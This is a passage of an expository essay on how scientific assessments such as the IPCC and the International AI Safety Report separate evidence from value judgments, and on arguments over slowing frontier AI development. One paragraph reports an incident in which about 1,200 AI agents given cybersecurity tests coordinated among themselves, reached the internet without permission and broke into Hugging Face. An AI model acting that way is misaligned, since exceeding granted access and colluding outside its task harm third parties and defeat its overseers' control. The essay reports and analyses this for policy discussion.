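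## Assessments that inform policy without prescribing it

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts review the research on a subject for people who have to make decisions about it. A single epidemiologist can label her own value judgments, but when hundreds of scientists write an assessment for nearly 200 governments, someone has to organise the labelling. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988. The IPCC calls its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that an assessment may describe options and their consequences but may not recommend one.

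The IPCC did not always keep to this boundary. According to Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, one of the working groups behind its first assessment in 1990 was a place to debate policies. Several developing countries worried that the participants, most of whom came from richer countries, would end up designing the world's climate policy. Governments therefore set up a separate committee to negotiate what became the UN climate convention, and the IPCC increasingly presented itself as a scientific body. Keeping rich countries' experts from setting policy for poorer countries was as much a function of the rule against prescribing policy as keeping politics out of science.

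### How the IPCC turns the rule into procedure

The IPCC's governing principles (2013) require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", but let them deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. Authors can estimate what a carbon tax would do to emissions and fuel prices, but they can't recommend the tax.

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), experts draft a report's outline at a scoping meeting, and governments then decide whether to commission the report and what it should cover. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The officials who run each working group choose the author teams and should aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of regions and a balance of men and women.

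Experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to describe conflicting views that have significant scientific support, especially when these matter to the policy debate. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see what a government asked for and whether the authors agreed to it.

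Authors also have to express uncertainty in standard terms. On the IPCC's scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" means at least 66% and "unlikely" means at most 33%. A separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, reflects how strong the evidence is and how much researchers agree.

Reporting likelihoods in fixed terms such as "unlikely" is close to what Richard Jeffrey wanted, since scientists report a probability and leave others to act on it. But each term covers a range of probabilities, so the scale works best for people whose thresholds for acting match its cutoffs. Suppose a regulator restricts a chemical if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 10%. If scientists tell her only that danger is "unlikely", the probability could be 2% or 30%, and she doesn't know what to do. If they say "very unlikely", which means at most 10%, she knows not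 to restrict it.

Governments then endorse the report. They accept the full chapters without discussing every line, but they approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. This is the short version that ministers and journalists usually read. Governments try to reach consensus, and one that still disagrees can have its view recorded. The summary has to be consistent with the chapters, and the procedures call for consulting the lead authors to ensure this.

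Governments edit the summary and approve it line by line, and the IPCC (2010) has listed this approval among the four main things that protect the integrity of its assessments. A minister whose own officials approved the summary can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of activists.

However, once governments have accepted the chapters, authors may still change them to match the summary. They have to list these changes in writing, which helps, but a suspicious reader will notice that political negotiation over the summary can lead to changes in the scientific text.

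Critics disagree about which way the process distorts the science. Mahony cites a 2013 study by Brysse and colleagues, who concluded that the IPCC tends to "err on the side of least drama". Its fourth assessment, for example, left out more extreme but very uncertain projections of sea-level rise, which a city planning flood defences would want to know about. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* reports a preprint by Galiani and colleagues with the opposite finding, that the summaries for policymakers are more extreme than the IPCC's technical summaries. Both could be right, since authors might leave out an alarming projection at the start and still sharpen the wording of the remaining findings at the end.

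### What counts as "dangerous" warming

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Like "safe" and "viable", "dangerous" contains a bridge premise. Suppose, using invented figures, that a low-lying island country would lose a tenth of its land at 1.5°C of warming and half of it at 2°C, while harvests in a cold inland country would improve until 2°C and then decline. Even if scientists established all of this exactly, they would not have found the temperature at which warming becomes dangerous, because that depends on how much each loss matters and whether one country's gains can make up for another's losses.

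To help governments make decisions, the IPCC's third assessment, published in 2001, included a diagram that became known as the "burning embers". Its columns turn redder as the temperature rises, to show how serious several kinds of harm become. Mahony, who interviewed the diagram's creators, explains that they wanted to judge the evidence themselves and leave governments to judge what was dangerous. But the creators still had to decide how red to make each column at each temperature.

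Governments disagreed about whether the authors had gone too far. A US government reviewer objected to even implying that there was enough evidence to judge what was dangerous, and considered this close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought the diagram showed danger beginning too late. When the authors revised it for the fourth assessment, a US reviewer found it almost "theological", while a German reviewer wanted more in the chapter on 2°C as a possible limit.

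The draft for the fifth assessment related the diagram to targets of 1.5°C and 2°C. At the meeting to approve the summary, the UK, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines so that the diagram would appear scientifically neutral. This would have left the more important value judgment in place, because the colours reflect the authors' own view of how bad each harm is. A line at 2°C, labelled as a target that governments are discussing, isn't a recommendation to adopt it. The assessment could help readers more by stating what makes a column turn red, for instance how many people lose their homes, so that someone with a different idea of danger could redraw the diagram.

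### The emissions figures that governments removed

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on how to cut emissions. The draft included figures that showed how much countries in each income group emitted. Governments removed these figures from the summary, but the full report still includes them.

The problem was more how countries were grouped than the data itself. Richer countries had accepted heavier obligations under the 1992 convention, and governments were negotiating a new agreement at the time. A hypothetical example with two groups of countries shows why diplomats would care which figures appeared.

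| | High-income group | Middle-income group |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions ten years ago | 10 billion tonnes | 8 billion tonnes |
| Emissions now | 10 billion tonnes | 16 billion tonnes |
| Population | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Emissions per person now | 10 tonnes | 4 tonnes |

A negotiator from a high-income country would point to the first two rows, because the other group caused all of the growth. Her counterpart would point to the last row, because each person in the high-income group emits two and a half times as much. Emissions over the past century would give a third comparison. As with counts of COVID-19 deaths, all of the numbers can be correct, but choosing one suggests who should do more.

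Governments therefore had a fair complaint about showing a single grouping. But deleting it was a poor answer, because a summary can be consistent with the full report and still leave out something that would influence the reader. Deleting it also moved the choice of what to compare from a chart anyone could criticise to a meeting few people could watch. Governments could instead have printed the figures by income, per person and over time, and said that each suggests a different way to share the burden.

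### Experts as mapmakers

Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown, two philosophers of science, think the IPCC's claim to be neutral is seriously misleading and has damaged its reputation. If the public expects the IPCC to make no value judgments, every one that a critic discovers looks like a broken promise. In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, they add that a public institution like science has to trade authority against autonomy, so scientists who want their findings to carry more weight in politics can expect less independence from it.

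Lidskog and Sundqvist observe in *Political Context* that the IPCC has made a strong scientific case for climate action without giving firm political advice. Nearly everyone may agree that some action is needed, but even that conclusion goes beyond the facts, because it requires a premise about which harms are worth preventing.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, accept that facts and values are entangled and conclude that experts should map the choices. Ottmar Edenhofer co-chaired the working group whose figures governments removed in 2014. In the model he developed with the philosopher Martin Kowarsch, experts and the people affected first agree on the problem or describe their rival versions of it. The experts then work out several routes, each with a goal, policies and their side effects, and state the value judgments behind each. The public debates the routes,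 politicians choose, and researchers later check what the chosen policy did.

Unlike Pielke's honest broker, the model assumes that people will change their goals along the way. Edenhofer and Kowarsch give the hypothetical example of a government that wants to limit warming to 2°C as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, so farmers grow large amounts of fuel crops. Clearing land for these crops releases carbon, and food prices rise. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and might even decide to relax the 2°C limit. It could not have weighed food against warming sensibly before somebody showed that the policy connected them.

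They would therefore like an assessment to show what the world would look like after 1.5°C, 2°C and 3.5°C of warming, including the costs of reaching each level. Readers could then judge the target as well as the means of reaching it. A minister could no longer claim that the science allowed only one route, because the assessment would describe others.

Experts who map policy options still have to decide which ones to include. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote Schattschneider's warning that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". They want policymakers and other affected people to help choose the options, which should reflect positions that people actually dispute. These are good precautions, but the options favored by people who aren't invited will still be missing.

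This problem came up in the fifth assessment. Many of its scenarios for limiting warming relied on growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. Suppose, to simplify, that the world can emit 600 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide before it exceeds its target, and emits 40 billion a year. It has 15 years left. If a modeller assumes that future generations will remove 400 billion tonnes with this technology, the world has 25 years. That assumption makes waiting ten years look compatible with the target, though nobody has recommended waiting, and makes the technology look like something every government should plan for.

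Mahony describes how critics accused modellers of telling policymakers what they wanted to hear. Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen argue that the IPCC acted as a "corridor-maker" as well as a mapmaker, because its models favour routes that make economic sense within the existing system and leave out more radical ones. Mercure, Barker and Salas similarly conclude in *The role of the IPCC in assessing actionable evidence for climate policymaking* that the scenarios put this working group in an implicitly prescriptive position, despite the rule against prescribing policy.

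The 2024 student thesis *Climate science advice and values* describes the mapping model as an attempt to deal with inductive risk by leaving the final choice to policymakers. Experts still decide when the evidence for each route is good enough to include it, so Havstad and Brown are right that nobody can draw a map without values. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model is still a large improvement on a bare recommendation to "aim for 2°C", because the critics could identify the technology in the scenarios and ask what would happen without it.

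In *To Assess or to Advocate*, Pielke gives the IPCC's neutrality a narrower meaning. He compares the IPCC to a government statistical agency, which would lose people's confidence if it promoted the president's policies with every unemployment report. He thinks the IPCC should act as a science arbiter, answering policymakers' factual questions. This is a sensible standard for questions such as whether storms have become stronger. It helps less with how to cut emissions, because the answer depends on which options someone thought worth studying.

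In 2026 the IPCC is preparing its seventh assessment and still promises not to prescribe policy. That has become harder since the Paris Agreement of 2015, because governments now ask less about whether to act and more about how. In January 2026 the United States announced it was leaving the IPCC. A government that doesn't take part can't block sentences in the summary, but its ministers can say they never agreed to them.

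### The same rule in AI

In November 2023, governments at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, commissioned an assessment of the risks of advanced AI and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. The assessment covers general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text and computer code.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, does not comment on which policies are appropriate. It explicitly leaves two judgments to policymakers: how to balance AI's opportunities against its risks, and how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous. Naming these judgments is more useful than only promising neutrality because it shows readers which questions the science does not settle.

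The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February. It likewise makes no specific policy recommendations, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) work very differently from the IPCC.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to cover | Governments, after experts draft an outline | The writers, after consultation |
| What governments do | Comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
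| Who has the last word on the text | Authors for the chapters, governments for the summary | The writers |

Governments could not have deleted a chart from the AI report the way they did in Berlin. But no government has agreed to its findings either, and a disclaimer states that they do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The AI report can also appear much faster, which matters because a statement about "current systems" can go out of date within months. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025 and came out about two months later.

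A report that is independent of governments can still be influenced by others. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make the systems being assessed, and some contributors also campaign for particular AI policies. It makes sense to consult the companies because they know things that outsiders don't. Readers could judge their influence if each review comment were published with the writers' reply, as the IPCC's procedures require.

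### Describing safety measures without recommending them

Bengio and colleagues call their account of risk management descriptive. They explain how developers test models for dangerous abilities, hire people to attack them, and report incidents, and note that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They also warn that there is little evidence on how well these practices work. Combining several safeguards protects better than relying on one, but a reader who knows this still has to decide how much protection to pay for.

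Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. This can allow a lot of risk to build up, even though it sounds like a technical measure. Suppose every company releases a model only if it raises the risk of some harm by no more than 10% above the existing level. After ten releases that each raise it by the full 10%, the risk is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1^10). It can reach that level without anyone breaking the rule or deciding that the total increase was acceptable.

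Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no established way to check companies' decisions about acceptable risk before they release a model. This shows governments that companies are already making this value judgment, and that doing nothing leaves it to them. Bengio and colleagues don't say what level of risk should be acceptable or who should decide.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ministers faced the same problem in March 2020, but with AI it lasts for years.

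Suppose a government must choose between passing a rule now and waiting a year, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a certain danger. The rule would prevent the harm, but if the danger isn't real, society would lose 10 units for nothing. The expected loss from acting now is 80% of 10, or 8 units. If the government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real, but if it is, the country will suffer some harm in the meantime.

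| Harm during the year, if the danger is real | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8 | Wait |
| 60 | 12 | 8 | Act now |

The two choices are equal when the harm is 40. Researchers can help estimate the harm, but someone has to put both losses into the same units. If the rule delays a useful medical tool and the danger is an attack on a power station, comparing those losses is a value judgment. Waiting also looks better here than it should, because a year of research might not reveal the truth.

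The dilemma is less severe if a rule is easy to undo. Suppose the rule lapses after a year unless legislators renew it, so that an unnecessary rule causes a loss of only 2 units. Acting now then has an expected loss of 1.6 and is better in both rows. A government can also act to learn more. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have called for, and begun to introduce, measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures have drawbacks too, but they produce the evidence the government is waiting for.

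The name "evidence dilemma" doesn't favour either side, since its definition includes both mistakes. It would mislead people only if they thought the two mistakes were always equally bad. A company that fears regulation and a family that fears a cyberattack could both accept the description and still disagree about what to do.

### Choosing which risks to assess

The 2026 report covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The previous edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because careful analysis is most valuable where the science is least developed, and because other assessments cover the broader concerns.

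Those are good reasons, but they depend on a value judgment. Someone whom an AI system unfairly rejected for a job might want more research on that harm rather than on one that may never happen. The new focus does include some harms that aren't speculative, such as scams, fake intimate images and effects on jobs. But a minister who reads only this report will learn a lot about biological weapons and little about biased hiring.

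The foreword states the narrower focus and a footnote lists what was dropped, which is better than how governments handled this in Berlin. A reader who disagrees knows what to look for elsewhere.

A bigger gap is in the coverage of AI's benefits. Bengio and colleagues say that AI brings significant benefits in health care, education and science, but they assess only the risks. The 2024 edition told policymakers to balance opportunities against risks, but it also did not attempt a full account of the benefits. A government that relies on either edition is in the position of the British cabinet in 2020, which had detailed advice about infections and very little about the economy.

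### The UN's panel on AI

A new United Nations body could help to fill this gap. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed 40 members, who serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The panel's task is to produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts, excluding military uses.

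Bengio and colleagues list the panel among assessments that address broader concerns than theirs, such as human rights, fairness and privacy. A wider mandate avoids excluding these subjects in advance, but the members still have to decide how much space to give each one. Because the General Assembly appoints the members, countries without large AI companies have a say in who does the assessing, which is what developing countries wanted from the IPCC in 1990. The members may still not study the options those countries care about.

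All three bodies promise not to prescribe policy, so the promise can't show which of them handles value judgments best. A better test is whether readers with different values can find a judgment and replace it with their own. Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, are a good test case. According to Bengio and colleagues, these models particularly benefit researchers and companies with few resources, but developers can't recall them after release and users can more easily remove their safeguards.

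An assessment that stopped there, with a note that it recommends nothing, would leave a minister to guess how the facts bear on her decision. Dropping the subject because governments disagreed about it would be worse. A mapped version could show her that a country mainly worried about depending on a few foreign companies has a reason to allow open release, while one mainly worried about misuse has a reason to require more testing first, because a mistake would be permanent. It could then estimate how far each policy would set back the other country's goal. The minister would still have to choose, and her critics could see which goal she had put first.

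## Factual claims and policy demands in AI safety

An assessment can leave a policy choice to the minister, but many people who study AI want to recommend a policy. A common demand in 2026 was that governments slow development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. Anyone who makes this demand is an issue advocate, which is a respectable role. But the demand combines at least six claims, and evidence can settle only some of them.

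| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI systems are doing more and more of the work of building AI | Measurement |
| This will soon make progress much faster | Expert judgment |
| Much faster progress could cause severe harm | Expert judgment, with some evidence from incidents |
| Slowing down would make that harm less likely | Expert judgment, with very little evidence |
| The extra safety is worth the delayed benefits | Value judgment |
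| Governments have the right to impose the delay | Value judgment |

Someone could accept every factual claim in the table and still oppose a slowdown because she thinks sick people shouldn't have to wait longer for new medicines.

### The evidence behind the factual claims

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, collect evidence on how far AI has taken over AI research. At Anthropic, a leading AI company, AI systems wrote a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company made these measurements itself, and the second depends on a judgement about what counts as high-level supervision. They also don't show how much faster the research is going, since an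 engineer whose AI writes most of the code may still spend most of the week deciding what to build.

An intelligence explosion would compress years of AI progress into months or less. Whether one happens depends partly on a quantity that Chan and colleagues call r, the returns to research effort. New ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more research. But once AI does all the research, better AI also means more research. If r is below 1, the difficulty grows faster than the research can offset it, and progress slows. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, it would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months.

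Other things might well hold research back. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would do so. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more, would matter.

Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment. Lermen (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, but cautions that such statements come from commercial companies. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) says he relied mainly on public papers and products, so outsiders can at least check most of his evidence. Others expect an intelligence explosion sooner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to the update's title, an intelligence explosion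 looks likely in 2027 "after all".

The evidence of harm comes partly from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. All of that happened, but predicting what more capable agents would do takes further judgment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

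Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says experts are divided over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. Soares is himself an advocate, and his ranges summarise opinions that nobody can check against past cases.

There is even less evidence on whether slowing down would help. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. One result gives his view some support. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time, according to Noahpinion's *Should we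 pace AI self-improvement*. If current models are that useful for safety research, an extra year of using them could help a lot. But this was a single project that compared the models with only two people, and an extra year does little good if a rival country keeps developing AI.

### What a slowdown would have to achieve

Suppose a slowdown would delay AI's benefits by a year, and that 5 million people would die because new treatments came a year late. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Counting only deaths, the slowdown is worth it if

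reduction in the chance of catastrophe × deaths in the catastrophe > 5 million

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Average lives saved if slowing cuts the chance by 2 percentage points | Average lives saved if it cuts the chance by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 million | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 20 million | 1 million |
| 8 billion | 160 million | 8 million |

Whether slowing AI development is justified depends on how well slowing works if the catastrophe would kill a billion people, but even a tiny reduction in risk is enough if it would kill everybody. This explains why people who fear extinction often seem unmoved by doubts about whether a slowdown would work.

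Counting only deaths is itself a value judgment. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than 8 billion deaths, because it also prevents future generations from existing, has more reason to slow down. Someone who thinks a government must not let patients die to guard against a speculative danger may refuse to slow down even in the bottom row.

The calculation also doesn't determine who has the right to decide. AI researchers know more than most people about the left-hand side of the inequality, but as Estlund argued about experts in general, knowing more doesn't entitle them to rule. It isn't obvious that the US government has the right to decide for patients in Kenya, either.

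### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By the next day, 1,224 people had signed it.

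The AI workers asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported this correctly. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) misreported it as a call to slow down now.

The conditional wording let people with very different forecasts sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao said that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". The 1,224 signatures therefore can't all be counted as votes for a slowdown.

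The signatures are easier to interpret than those on the Great Barrington Declaration because Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's employees had signed. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, he put it at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google, though this doesn't show what the other employees thought.

Asking only for tools is more modest than asking for a slowdown, but it still depends on a value judgment, because a government can misuse those tools. Chan and colleagues mention that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. The signatories must think having the option is worth that risk, and they could have stated that judgment.

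Soares criticised the statement for "softpedaling". He objected particularly to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because it treats AI as a good thing that needs some extra care. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Soares on his blog, thought the signatories had said about as much as they could without losing support. Both have a point, since a vaguer statement attracts more signatures but readers learn less from each one.

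A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, was much more demanding, but it had over 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely. The separate condition for the public is a good idea, because scientists can't consent on the public's behalf. But "safely" still depends on a bridge premise about how much risk is acceptable, which the scientists would have to supply.

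### Amodei's two essays

Amodei had signed the employees' statement, and in September he went further, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He says two factual considerations convinced him: AI's growing role in building AI, and the Hugging Face incident. The premise that links them to a slowdown comes earlier in the essay, where he says that building AI too fast is reckless and that not building it deprives humanity of its benefits. He feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he doesn't say how much delay he would accept, so a reader who shares both concerns can't tell whether she agrees with him.

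Amodei also has a commercial interest. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A coordinated slowdown could protect a company that is already ahead, and he says it would spare developers from sacrificing commercial advantage. This is a good reason to have someone else check his claims, though it doesn't make them false. To his credit, the first step of his plan is to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies with an employee's access.

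In November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation, including independent audits and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a pause is feasible is mostly a factual question about China, computer chips and inspections, while its desirability depends on how much he values AI's benefits and fears authoritarian governments, and on his belief that companies can build AI safely.

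In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz repeats the writer Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, his objection is about feasibility, and better inspections might remove it. Otherwise, inspections would not address his objection.

Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Few chief executives say that much, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would recognise the evidence and act on it. A company could answer this doubt by naming in advance a test result that would convince it, and letting the outside evaluators judge whether that result had occurred.

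### The intelligence explosion paper

Chan and colleagues separate factual claims from policy recommendations better than Amodei does. They review the evidence, then the possible effects, and then make recommendations. They also repeatedly say where the evidence is weak, so a reader can accept their review and still reject their recommendations. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

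The policies that Chan and colleagues propose need premises of very different strength. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI. That is easy to justify, because people who fear an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it would both like to know whether one is starting. They also want governments to consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. To support such limits, a reader has to care more about the danger than about the benefits she might lose.

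Chan and colleagues tell policymakers to weigh the danger of an unchecked explosion against the costs of delay and the potential for abuse of power. They don't do this themselves, and they give no probability of catastrophe to help others do it. Yet they call for urgent action because the stakes are high. Their unstated premise is that a government should prepare for an enormous harm even when nobody knows how likely it is. Most people would probably accept that premise as a reason for a reporting requirement, but fewer would accept it as a reason for a speed limit.

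### The case against slowing down

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The remark combines a forecast that the leading country will gain a decisive advantage with an unstated value judgment that an American victory is worth the added risk. Chan and colleagues partly agree with the forecast. They think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. But they also think this could tempt rivals to strike first, and they recommend international agreements, so the forecast alone doesn't settle whether to race.

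Trump hasn't refused every precaution. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its accord with AI companies recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American hegemony. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China, but a warning can be correct even if the person giving it has a selfish motive.

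The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case against drastic measures in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They say that calling AI normal is a description of today's AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. Few people on either side label their claims so clearly. They would rather make society resilient to AI's harms than restrict who can build it, partly because restrictions could concentrate power.

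AI has taken over coding at Anthropic quickly, which is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It isn't strong evidence, because one would expect AI companies to adopt AI fastest, and hospitals and courts may take much longer. Still, an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies before anyone else had adopted much AI. One could ask Narayanan and Kapoor a version of Alexander's question, which is what they would recommend if AI research became ten times faster.

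### Bengio's two roles

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which makes no policy recommendations. As an advocate, he also signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence and co-wrote the policy proposals in the September paper. Sören Mindermann, his scientific adviser on the report, was another co-author of the proposals.

The International AI Safety Report says that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and that he has ultimate responsibility for it. These statements can both be true, but a sceptic will notice that the 2026 edition narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI, which are the risks Bengio campaigns about. The report gives other reasons for this focus, and there is no sign that he chose it because of his campaigning, but readers can't rule that out.

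The best defence of the arrangement is that two of the best-known sceptics of drastic measures contributed, Kapoor in the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. Bengio, the chair, has also made his opinions public, so critics can look for their influence in the text more easily than if he had kept them to himself.

Even so, Pielke's advice to leave honest brokering to committees is sensible here. Bengio could continue his advocacy but share the chair with someone who opposes a slowdown, giving that person an equal say over which risks the assessment covers. If the two agreed on a finding, a minister would have much better reason to believe it than if either had announced it alone.

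### How much evidence should governments wait for?

Some people respond to warnings about AI by calling for "evidence-based AI policy", by which they mean that governments shouldn't regulate until the evidence is strong. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when similar language helped delay regulation and protect industry.

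By the formula for inductive risk, a legislator who won't act until she is 90% sure of a danger is treating an unnecessary rule as nine times worse than a harm she failed to prevent. She may have good reasons, for instance if the rule would be very hard to repeal. But the ratio of nine doesn't come from the evidence, so she can't claim that only her opponents' policy depends on values.

The comparison with tobacco has limits. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, while the evidence for an AI catastrophe is indirect. Governments can also act early against a danger that never arrives, as the United States did with its swine flu programme in 1976.

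Casper and colleagues want governments to take evidence into account. They argue that regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they discuss 15 goals that would serve this aim. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford is more favourable to the phrase "evidence-based", but his proposals overlap with theirs. In a 2025 *Science* article, he and his colleagues argued that policy should both draw on evidence and speed up its production.

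In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) says he thinks AI also lacks a way to form a scientific consensus, which he distinguishes from producing evidence and synthesising it. NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet researchers had very little evidence about what people use AI models for. Bommasani considers Bengio's assessment the best synthesis available and wants NeurIPS to organise the search for consensus, using the IPCC as a model.

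This could be valuable if researchers stick to questions such as whether a safety test works. But a "scientific consensus on AI policy" could easily make agreement about facts look like agreement about what to do, as the title of the John Snow Memorandum did. NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI industry funding, as Bommasani acknowledges.

Both groups would probably welcome the reporting requirements that Chan and colleagues suggest, but they could still disagree about what a government should do while it waits for the reports.

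### Practices for advocates

An advocate can publish evidence and policy demands separately. In June, Anthropic published its measurements together with a suggestion of global coordination to slow or pause AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. If Anthropic had published the measurements separately, people who distrust its motives might have found them easier to use. Separation has limited value, though, because an advocate can still choose which evidence to publish, and reporters will cover the evidence and the demands in the same story.

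Conditional recommendations are harder to misuse if readers notice the condition. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends that the United States preserve its options because nobody knows how AI will develop. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) reports that RAND's strategy aims to secure American geopolitical advantage and ensure humanity's survival. Because these aims are stated, a Brazilian official can see that she shares only the second and ask which recommendations would remain without the first.

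Advocates should also say which role they are speaking in. Clark has been a company co-founder, a newsletter writer, a forecaster, a co-author of policy proposals and a signatory of the employees' statement. Each role is legitimate, but a reader who sees his name in all five places may mistake his views for five independent opinions.

The rarest practice is to say what evidence would change one's mind. It is also the most useful, because it shows which factual claims the demand depends on. An advocate could put all of this in a short paragraph (again with invented figures):

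"One company reports that AI does a quarter of its research with little supervision. I think there is a 50% chance that AI progress will be ten times faster by 2029. I think a one-year international slowdown would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and I would accept a year's delay in new medicines in exchange. Others may not, and elected legislatures should decide. I would drop my demand for a slowdown if China refused to take part, or if independent measurements showed that research wasn't speeding up."

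An opponent can now reply to the part she rejects. If she thinks the reduction would be only 0.1 points, they can argue about inspections and rival countries. If she accepts all the numbers but still won't delay the medicines, further research on AI is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

### Will anyone listen?

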